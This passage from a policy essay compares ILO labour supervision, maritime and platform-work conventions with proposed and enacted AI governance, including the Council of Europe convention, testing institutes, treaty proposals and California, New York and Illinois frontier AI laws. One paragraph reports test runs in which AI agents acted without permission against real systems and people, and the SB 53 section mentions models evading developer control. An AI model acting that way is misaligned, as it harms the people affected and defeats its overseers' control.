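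Supervision starts with a report that each state must submit every three years on how it applies the fundamental ILO conventions it has ratified. The Committee of Experts, a panel of twenty independent jurists, compares the country's law and practice with the convention. It publishes "observations" on serious problems and sends "direct requests", mostly technical questions, to the government. Unions and employers' associations receive copies of the government's report and can send the experts their own comments. These comments are the main check on the government's report, and nobody has an equivalent right to comment on an AI developer's report.

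The Conference Committee on the Application of Standards, made up of governments, employers and unions, then takes up about 25 of the worst cases each year. It asks each government to explain itself in front of the other members, and it may recommend a change in the law or a visit by ILO officials.

States are becoming less diligent about reporting. The ILO received 95% of the reports it requested in 1957, about 70% in 2009 and slightly less in 2019. According to Van Thiel, this is because many governments cannot cope with the paperwork from so many ratifications, and others would rather avoid the experts' scrutiny.

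Without waiting for a report, unions and employers can file a "representation" alleging that a state has broken a convention it ratified. A three-member tripartite committee examines the claim. A more serious "complaint" can come from another state that has ratified the same convention, from the Governing Body or from any Conference delegate, so a single union delegate can start one. The Governing Body may respond by appointing a Commission of Inquiry, which it had done only 15 times by 2024. The commission's three independent members investigate and make recommendations. The state then has three months to accept them or say whether it will take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court.

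A state can avoid most of these procedures by not ratifying. The exception is the Committee on Freedom of Association, founded in 1951, which hears complaints from unions and employers against any member state. The ILO reasons that freedom to organise is one of its founding principles, so a state accepts it by joining. Complainants don't have to try their national courts first. The committee received 3,417 complaints between 1951 and 2021, half of them from Latin America.

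American unions have brought complaints to this committee even though the United States has ratified neither of the two main conventions on union rights. In 2007 the committee found that a North Carolina law barring public employees from collective bargaining conflicted with ILO principles, and it asked the US government to promote a change. North Carolina kept the law, and the committee could do nothing further.

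The ILO's committees cannot give binding interpretations of its conventions; only the International Court of Justice or a special tribunal, which the ILO has never set up, can do so. The employers' group used this limit in a long dispute over strikes. The Committee on Freedom of Association had treated the right to strike as essential since 1952, and the Committee of Experts read it into the 1948 convention on freedom of association, which doesn't mention strikes. According to *O direito de greve*, employers challenged that reading from 1989 and denied that the experts had any authority to interpret conventions. In 2012 they would not agree to a list of cases, so the Conference Committee examined none that year.

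In May, the International Court of Justice (2026) found by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike, but it did not define the right's exact scope (UN Geneva, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, 2026). Third World Network notes that the ILO had asked the world court to interpret a convention only once before, in 1932. The opinion came fourteen years after supervision broke down. Developers given seats on an AI oversight body could similarly delay its work by disputing its powers.

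### The last resort

If a state ignores a Commission of Inquiry, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the Governing Body recommend to the Conference whatever action it considers "wise and expedient" to secure compliance. The 1919 constitution provided for economic sanctions, but members worried that these might extend as far as a general boycott, and the ILO never used them. The current article specifies no penalty and depends on member states to carry out whatever the Conference approves.

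The Conference has used Article 33 three times. In 2000, after a Commission of Inquiry had found widespread forced labour in Myanmar, it asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with the country and make sure they were not helping the practice to continue. The US Congress cited that resolution in 2003 when it banned imports from Myanmar. The military government let in an ILO liaison officer in 2002, agreed to a complaints procedure in 2007 and made forced labour a crime in 2012, and the ILO then lifted most of its measures. The pressure probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because the generals also had other reasons for opening up the country. The abuses returned after the 2021 coup, and in June 2025 the Conference invoked Article 33 against Myanmar again.

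A year later, the global union federation IndustriALL was still asking for tougher sanctions and an end to Myanmar's trade preferences (Singsit, 2026, *IndustriALL demands ILO cut funding to Myanmar junta over labour abuse*). In November 2026, a Myanmar union confederation filed a new complaint over the junta's tax and remittance demands. The ILO will consider it early in 2027 (Aung Naing, 2026, *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta’s tax and remittance demands*).

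Belarus was the other target of Article 33, the ILO's last resort, in 2023, for suppressing independent unions. A Commission of Inquiry had reported on the country in 2004. The European Union responded to the findings in 2007 by withdrawing Belarus's trade preferences, which raised tariffs on its exports sixteen years before the ILO used Article 33. Bart (2026), in *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo*, describes a series of meetings where Belarusian union representatives discussed how to put the ILO's decisions into effect.

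### Platform work and the people who label data

The ILO's newest convention deals with software that manages people. On 12 June 2026 the Conference adopted Convention No. 193, on decent work in the platform economy, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among those that voted against it, and the United Kingdom, Argentina and Bangladesh among those that abstained. The treaty covers digital platforms that organise or facilitate paid work, from taxi driving to computer work, but not sites that only carry job advertisements.

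The convention matters to AI developers because it covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation. Developers rely on people to label images, rank a model's answers or screen out violent material, and often find them through platforms. These workers would gain some rights whatever their contracts call them, including the rights to organise and to have a safe and healthy working environment. Other protections depend on their legal status. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage where one exists, but a state need only consider whether to apply one to the self-employed.

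*The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) goes through the convention article by article, including its rules on automated management, the first in any ILO convention. Before a worker starts, the platform must explain whether it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to make decisions about it, and how far they affect working conditions. If such a system makes a significant decision that harms someone's access to work, the worker can ask for a written explanation. If it withholds pay, suspends an account or ends the engagement, the worker can also ask for a review, and the state must ensure "appropriate human involvement".

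Suppose a platform's software rates a data labeller in Nairobi as too slow and closes her account. Under a national law that followed the convention, she could demand the reasons in writing and ask for a review. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues that a person must then look at the facts and be able to reverse the decision, since software that repeated the same calculation would not be reviewing anything. The convention's text doesn't quite say that, and a platform's lawyers might argue that a brief human check is "appropriate" enough. The record does little to clarify the wording, because the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled that article behind closed doors. The Conference also ran out of time to finish the non-binding recommendation that would have given more detailed guidance.

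The wording is soft in other places too. States must take "appropriate measures", and the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern the contract. Abbott and colleagues would say these phrases loosen a formally binding duty. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* counts the broad definitions as a win for workers but says labour groups had to give up or weaken other demands to get a deal.

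No state appears to have ratified the convention yet. Unions are campaigning for ratification; BWI's *Mauritius*, for example, describes a September meeting with the country's labour minister. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) considers American ratification unlikely but warns that the convention will affect US companies wherever they use platform workers in a country that ratifies it. If Kenya ratified it, an American platform could have to answer to a labeller in Nairobi under Kenyan law, even though the US government voted against the convention.

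Even with full ratification, the convention would not cover a labeller who works in an outsourcing firm's office with no platform involved, although similar software may manage her. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 survey of 6,047 managers in six countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the United States, 90% of the managers worked at firms that used at least one tool to assign, monitor or evaluate work automatically, and the average for the European countries was 79%. Most of those firms are not platforms. The convention can protect some of the people who help to make a model, but it has no rule on testing models before release and does not protect the people whom those models might harm.

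### Ships from countries that stay out

One ILO treaty, the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, applies to companies much more directly. It has been in force since 2013 and replaced dozens of older conventions with a single code for work at sea. It sets standards for seafarers' hours, wages, cabins, food and medical care. More than a hundred states have ratified it, and ships registered in those states make up well over 90% of the world's merchant tonnage.

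Enforcement starts with the flag state, the country where the owner has registered the ship. A ship of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages must carry a certificate showing that the flag state, or a surveying company acting for it, has inspected working conditions on board. It must also carry a two-part declaration. The flag state sets out its legal requirements in the first part, and the shipowner states in the second how it will meet them on that ship. An inspector must approve the owner's part before the ship gets its certificate. This arrangement is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

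Ports provide the second check. When a foreign ship docks in a ratifying state, an inspector can ask for its papers and will normally accept a valid certificate. If the papers are missing, something looks wrong or a crew member complains, the inspector can examine the ship itself. If conditions clearly endanger the crew, or breaches are serious or repeated, the ship must stay in port until the owner fixes the problem or agrees a plan to do so. In the convention's first year, authorities in the Paris Memorandum, an inspection agreement that covers Canada and much of Europe, detained 113 ships for such breaches.

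The treaty also affects ships from countries that have not ratified it, because ratifying states must treat those ships no more favourably than ships from countries that have. A ship without a certificate therefore faces a fuller inspection, and possibly a delay, at every port in a ratifying state. This gives American shipowners a commercial reason to comply, even though the United States has not ratified the treaty. The US Coast Guard offers their ships a statement of voluntary compliance to show to foreign inspectors.

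| | Most ILO conventions | Maritime Labour Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it bind?** | Ratifying states, and employers there through national law | Also any foreign ship that calls at a ratifying state's port |
| **What do they owe?** | Often general duties that each state must work out in detail | Detailed standards, plus the owner's own written plan for the ship |
| **Who can detect a breach?** | National inspectors and unions | Flag-state surveyors, port inspectors and the crew |
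| **Who decides?** | National authorities and courts; the ILO's committees can only advise | The port authority, which must pay compensation if it detains a ship unduly |
| **What follows?** | National penalties, if any, and bad publicity for the state | The ship cannot sail |

The system still fails many seafarers. In 2024, owners abandoned more than 3,000 seafarers on over 300 ships, often without pay and sometimes without food, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation. An owner who has run out of money may abandon a ship, so the threat of detaining it is no deterrent. Since 2017 the convention has required insurance against abandonment, but some ships sail without it.

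Port countries can enforce the convention because a cargo ship has to dock somewhere, and because detaining one ship does them little harm. AI developers similarly need customers and data centres abroad, so a treaty could let each member state demand the same safety evidence from every developer that sold there, wherever it was based. Enforcement would be harder than with ships, because a country that shut out one of the few leading models would deprive its own companies of it and might also have to stand up to the developer's government.

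### Has the ILO ever enforced anything?

In 2005 the Canadian labour lawyer Brian Langille wrote that the ILO "has never 'enforced' anything". He described its supervision as moral persuasion and, at most, public shaming. He argued that countries that compete by cutting labour standards will stop only if binding law makes them. Since the ILO has no power to do that, he thought its founders had given it an impossible task. The use of Article 33 since then mostly supports him, because each measure taken under it has depended on what individual states chose to do.

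In *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters*, Menashe (2026) accepts much of this but thinks Langille looked for enforcement in the wrong place. In her account, the ILO supplies the standards, and others with more power enforce them. Governments can withdraw trade preferences, brands can cancel orders, and courts can issue judgments. All three increasingly take their rules from the ILO's texts and the opinions of its committees, even where no law requires it.

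Some of her evidence comes from company codes of conduct. Early codes tended to cover wages, hours and safety but leave out the right to organise, which managers liked less. More recent codes cite ILO conventions more fully and precisely. The Bangladesh Accord, a factory safety agreement between clothing brands and unions, has ILO representatives on its steering committee.

Trade agreements provide stronger evidence because they carry penalties. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government can bring a case over union rights at a single factory, and the penalties can fall directly on the business. In 2021, as part of the remedy in one such case, the United States and Mexico asked the ILO to observe a vote on a union contract at a General Motors plant in Mexico. The workers rejected the contract and later elected an independent union. Also in 2021, a panel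 under the trade agreement between the European Union and South Korea found that its labour clauses were legally binding and interpreted them using the principles of the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association. Korea ratified three fundamental conventions that April, after years of European pressure.

Courts have also relied on the ILO. In *Demir v. Turkey* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights reversed its earlier case law and recognised a right to collective bargaining, drawing on ILO standards that it considered common ground among most states. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied on the ILO's committees in a 2021 opinion on union rights and strikes. The committees' opinions are not binding, but they can carry legal force once a court adopts them.

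Menashe also reports cases in which legal measures had limited effect. In 2017 a panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws but dismissed the American complaint, because nobody had proved that the failure affected trade. Mexico's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the Inter-American Court's advisory opinions do not bind Mexican judges. Researchers found that the United Kingdom's Modern Slavery Act changed little. The Act requires large companies to report what they are doing about forced labour in their supply chains, but a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing.

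A larger weakness is that most of Menashe's evidence concerns what documents say. Codes, treaties and judgments cite the ILO more than they used to, but this doesn't show that fewer children work on coffee farms. To show that, researchers would have to compare workplaces these schemes cover with similar ones they don't. The outside enforcers also have their own interests. Governments have let politics influence how they apply trade preferences, and brands choose standards that suit their marketing. Menashe acknowledges that such choices can fragment enforcement, and argues that tying every scheme to the ILO's interpretations would prevent this.

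Langille is right about what the ILO can do alone, but Menashe shows that a weak organisation can still have influence if it writes rules that stronger ones want to use. Trade officials and judges could borrow from the ILO because it had spent decades producing detailed conventions and applying them to particular cases. No comparable rules exist yet for testing frontier models, so a court or trade panel trying to hold a developer to an international standard would have little to cite beyond the developers' own frameworks.

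## Treaties and public oversight bodies for AI

Courts may eventually be able to cite a treaty as an international standard for AI. On 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Its member states negotiated the convention with the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, although it has not yet taken effect.

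The convention would bind states, which must then regulate AI at home. They must apply principles including transparency, accountability and privacy, and give people a way to complain if an AI system violates their rights. Article 16, which comes closest to a safety framework, requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must include testing before a system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". The convention does not list tests or set a threshold of size or capability. It rates high on obligation but low on precision on the scales of Abbott and colleagues.

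### How much the convention leaves to each state

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a formal declaration, which it may amend at any time.

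Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three declarations, by Norway, Ukraine and the European Union. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine chose other measures but did not list them. The European Union will apply the convention through its AI Act. If Norway and Ukraine both ratify, a developer selling the same model in both countries could have quite different duties in each under the same treaty. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* records an objection, raised during drafting, that the text did not cover public and private actors equally, and a call for states to correct this by applying the convention fully to companies.

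States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence, or research on systems "not yet made available for use" unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. The research exemption may matter most to frontier developers, because they test for dangerous capabilities before release and their own staff may use a model long before customers do. The convention does not define "made available", so a company could argue that a model used only by its staff is still research.

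Only governments will sit in the Conference of the Parties, the convention's follow-up body. Each state must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the convention and help states settle disputes amicably, but it cannot impose penalties, and the convention creates no court. Any real enforcement would come from the independent oversight bodies that each state must set up and give adequate powers and staff. A state can leave the convention with a little over three months' notice.

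By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Albania was the most recent to sign, in June (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

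### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models, but their governments have so far agreed only to talk. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published a list of outcomes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one. The lists match on AI, except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence". The governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due in November, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

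These are written commitments, but neither government's sentence on the channel defines an incident or gives an opening date for the channel. They also bind only the governments. If a Chinese developer's model broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington only if the developer had told Beijing, and the agreement doesn't require developers to do that. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the summit's new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

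Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but no details of what they would require. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was one side's spoken account, and neither side has explained how the arrangement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The leaders still disagreed on regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that rules could hamper innovation.

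American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the US administration changed. Later in 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn summits, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

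### Government testers without a veto

Some governments test frontier models themselves. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Both depend on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the American body access to major new models before and after release. Wang and colleagues credited this access in their scoring.

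A developer can refuse testing, because neither government set up its institute with the power to demand a model or block a release. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make testing mandatory. Until the law requires testing, an institute that wants to test the next model has a reason not to offend its developer. If an institute finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and its own ministers, and it can publish its findings.

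The institutes publish research on testing methods and results for particular models, some of which is unwelcome to developers. In July 2026 the British institute described AI agents that acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month.

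Other countries have mostly copied the approach of a testing body without enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and almost every body that evaluates models lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the European Union, whose AI Office can enforce duties on developers, none of the twenty legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The prohibitions also covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as model capabilities, so officials would usually have to wait for misuse before they could intervene.

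### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organisation that would certify countries and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. Their scheme has five parts:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for frontier models.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator to apply them to developers.
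3. The International AI Organization checks the state's rules and oversight, and certifies the state if they are good enough.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to it.
5. After a period of notice, a state must have these trade bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

The fifth part, which Trager and colleagues present as an option, addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would rather let others bear the cost of cutting off trade. Suppose refusing an uncertified country's goods costs a member 3, while failing to refuse them costs it 5 in lost access to the other members' markets. The member then does better by enforcing the ban, and members that wanted to stop enforcing it would have to coordinate. But these figures apply only if the uncertified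 country is easy to do without. If most of the world's businesses use its models, refusing its goods might cost each member 10, and members would rather give up their certificates.

The proposal borrows from existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. Trager and colleagues chose national regulators over international inspectors, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because governments fear that inspectors might pass a developer's secrets to a rival country. A state without the staff to monitor its own developers could ask the organisation to do it. A small group of states could start the scheme and admit others later. It would cover only civilian AI, so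 a model built under a government's direct authority for its army or intelligence services would be exempt.

Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban. They can find a banned chemical in a shipment, but a pump looks the same whichever AI model an engineer used to design it. Importers would have to declare which AI they and their suppliers had used, and somebody would have to audit the declarations. Trager and colleagues also suggest exploring a registry that gives every specialised AI chip its own identity number. This would help regulators identify where companies could be training large models, but not which products the models had helped to make.

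### A treaty with the power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of AI models once the computation used to train them passed a set threshold. Auditors would examine the model, its protection against theft and the developer's governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. A developer could continue only while its audits were satisfactory, and the network could order a pause in development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

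Engineers often estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters in a model (its learned numbers) by the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

This threshold is between the 10²⁴ that Trager and colleagues suggest and the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start as low as 10²¹. Computation is a convenient measure because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers, so governments can detect and count it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a developer could train a model within a limit of 10²⁵ that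 would once have needed 8 × 10²⁵. One proposal has states meet every year in Geneva to review the threshold, and some researchers think it may need changing every couple of months.

The harder problem is deciding what evidence justifies a pause. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, therefore wants tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts get further with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil, whom they also cite, would require developers to produce positive evidence that a model is safe. If the results are unclear, the developer would continue under Righetti's approach but stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

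Evaluation results are often unclear. Small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and the British institute has warned that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. Regulators who took Miotti and Wasil's rule literally might have to stop every model above the threshold. The trial Righetti describes would be slow, so regulators who followed his rule might never stop a model in time. A network of institutes would also need a way to settle disagreements, because the American institute might clear a model that the Chinese one wanted to pause.

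| | Council of Europe convention | Certification of countries | Conditional safety treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it bind?** | Ratifying states, which choose how to cover private companies | Certified states, and developers there through national law | Ratifying states, and developers there that train above the threshold |
| **What do they owe?** | Broad measures against risks to rights and democracy | National rules that meet international minimum standards | Audits of models, security and governance |
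| **Who can detect a breach?** | National oversight bodies | National regulators, with the organisation checking on them | The auditors |
| **Who decides?** | National authorities; the Conference of the Parties can only recommend | The organisation | The network of safety institutes |
| **What follows?** | Whatever national law provides | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | A pause in development |

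The two proposals are stronger than the convention on the last two questions, but no government has adopted either. The conditional treaty would also require the largest change to the institutes, which now rely on developers to grant them access and would need the power to shut down the developers' most valuable projects.

### Who would take the workers' seats?

An AI organisation could instead copy the ILO, where unions and employers vote on standards and help to supervise them. Romano (1996), in *The ILO System of Supervision and Compliance Control*, considered what environmental treaties, especially the climate convention, could learn from it. He thought highly of the ILO's supervision, but doubted that its most distinctive feature, the participation of unions and employers, would transfer. Workers' organisations started most of the cases against governments and sent 121 of the 159 comments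 that the Committee of Experts received in 1995. Romano thought unions could do this because they take part in all of the ILO's work, from writing standards to supervising them. Environmental groups have no such role in a treaty run by governments, so including them only in supervision would achieve much less.

The Council of Europe convention has the weakness that Romano described. The organisation says 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry helped to develop the text, but they have no seats in the Conference of the Parties, which may only invite such groups to hearings. A new AI organisation would be freer than the climate convention was, because its founders could give outsiders votes from the start, though they would have to decide which outsiders to include.

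The employers' seats would be easy to fill, but the largest developers might dominate them. At the ILO, employers' delegates speak for thousands of firms with different interests, whereas here about a dozen developers would speak for themselves. Hospitals, banks and other companies that rely on AI would be a useful counterweight, since they suffer when a model is unreliable.

No group fits the workers' seats as neatly. Factory workers are often both in danger and able to see the danger, but with frontier AI these are different groups. A developer's mostly non-union staff can see a breach, but many of them own shares in the company. Data labellers have their own grievances about pay and treatment, but they rarely see the safety tests. The wider public would bear much of the harm but cannot observe the breach. Trager and colleagues would put technical experts and civil society groups on the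 board of their proposed organisation, alongside states with and without frontier developers. Such groups can understand the evidence and may be willing to complain, but most have no members inside the companies to tell them when something is wrong. They could do a union's job only if developers' staff were free to pass them information.

The ILO's slow pace is another obstacle. Romano found that its procedures could not resolve serious violations quickly, and he worried about this for the environment, where damage builds up during the proceedings. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so a finding two years later would be of little use.

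Other parts of the ILO's system would be easier to apply to AI. Romano credited most of the system's success to the routine review of states' reports. By contrast, he noted that states had never used the formal dispute procedures in environmental treaties. The harm was spread so widely that no single state had much reason to bring a case against another. The risks of a frontier model are spread at least as widely, and the Council of Europe convention leaves disputes between states to negotiation. Romano advised designers to start with a modest system and plan to strengthen it. The convention allows this because states can add further agreements to it, but the ILO had more than seventy years to grow in this way.

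### If the home states stay out

The ILO reserves ten government seats on its executive council for the states of "chief industrial importance". An AI organisation built the same way would have to start with the United States and China. Neither looks likely to accept such a body's authority soon. China has not signed the Council of Europe convention. The Biden administration signed it for the United States, but ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Trump opposes international regulation. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, concludes that international instruments cannot bind a US government that sees control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks other countries should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

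A treaty can still reach a developer from a country that hasn't joined if the developer sells in one that has, much as port inspections reach ships from countries outside the maritime convention. In its declaration, the EU committed to applying the Council of Europe convention to private companies that place AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based. An American developer that sells in Europe would therefore fall under the convention without a Senate vote. The threat to withhold chips would be much less effective against the United States, because American companies such as Nvidia design most advanced chips, although they depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands.

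Researchers disagree about how far such market rules would change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full safety documents only for Europe, because the paperwork costs little compared with training. The opposing argument is that measures such as testing and safeguards apply to the whole model, and that making a weaker version for other markets would cost more than meeting the strict standard in all of them. This may well be true of a model on general sale. But market rules give no protection against a model that an American company trains and uses only in its own offices in California, since the company isn't selling anything that a foreign government could refuse.

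## US laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, has applied to developers of the most powerful models since 1 January 2026. A model that an American company trains and uses only in its own California offices is still subject to California law. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, but Congress has passed no equivalent.

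All three states require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it, follow it, and make no materially false statement about doing so. The laws let the developer choose which tests to run, so companies can have different legal duties. For example, a company whose framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model breaks the law if it releases one without that test, while a rival that never made the promise can legally skip it. This is Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency approves the framework and the legislature sets no minimum standard for its contents.

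### From company policy to statute

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter. The 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to have a way to shut a model down, and to get an outside audit every year. Eight of the state's members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). He vetoed the bill that September.

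Newsom then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so the state would trust them to design their own precautions but make them disclose enough for others to check. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines in July (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the result "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had given up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

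In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but complained that some developers reported too little or too inconsistently. This history fits Wildeford's argument that pledges show legislators what is workable quite well, although California would have regulated sooner if the governor had signed SB 1047.

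### SB 53 clause by clause

SB 53 defines most of the words in the first section's example promise, "We will test our models for dangerous capabilities before release," but lets the company decide what "test" means.

The law's "we" is a frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just qualify:

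6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward this threshold, so a company can't avoid these duties by moving its research into a subsidiary that sells nothing.

The law replaces "dangerous" with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law also replaces "release" with "deploy", meaning to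 make the model available to a third party for anything other than development or evaluation.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't specify how good each approach must be.

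| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially changed model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments and the extent of outside testing | No later than deployment |
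| Send the state a summary of risk assessments from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

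The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk that fine. The law also doesn't give any official the power to delay a release.

The law is even weaker at detecting violations, because no inspectorate can visit developers, though it does protect some employees who report violations. Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

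### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill after negotiating changes for legislators to pass later, as New York's process allows. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the changes brought the act close to SB 53. One of these changes removed a requirement for developers to undergo audits, after months of talks in which the industry had a strong influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The act does create a state office to oversee developers.

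Illinois restored the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Much of the technology industry lobbied against it, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. The framework and audit duties start a year after the rest of the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, gives the maximum penalty as $3 million in its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

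| | California | New York | Illinois |
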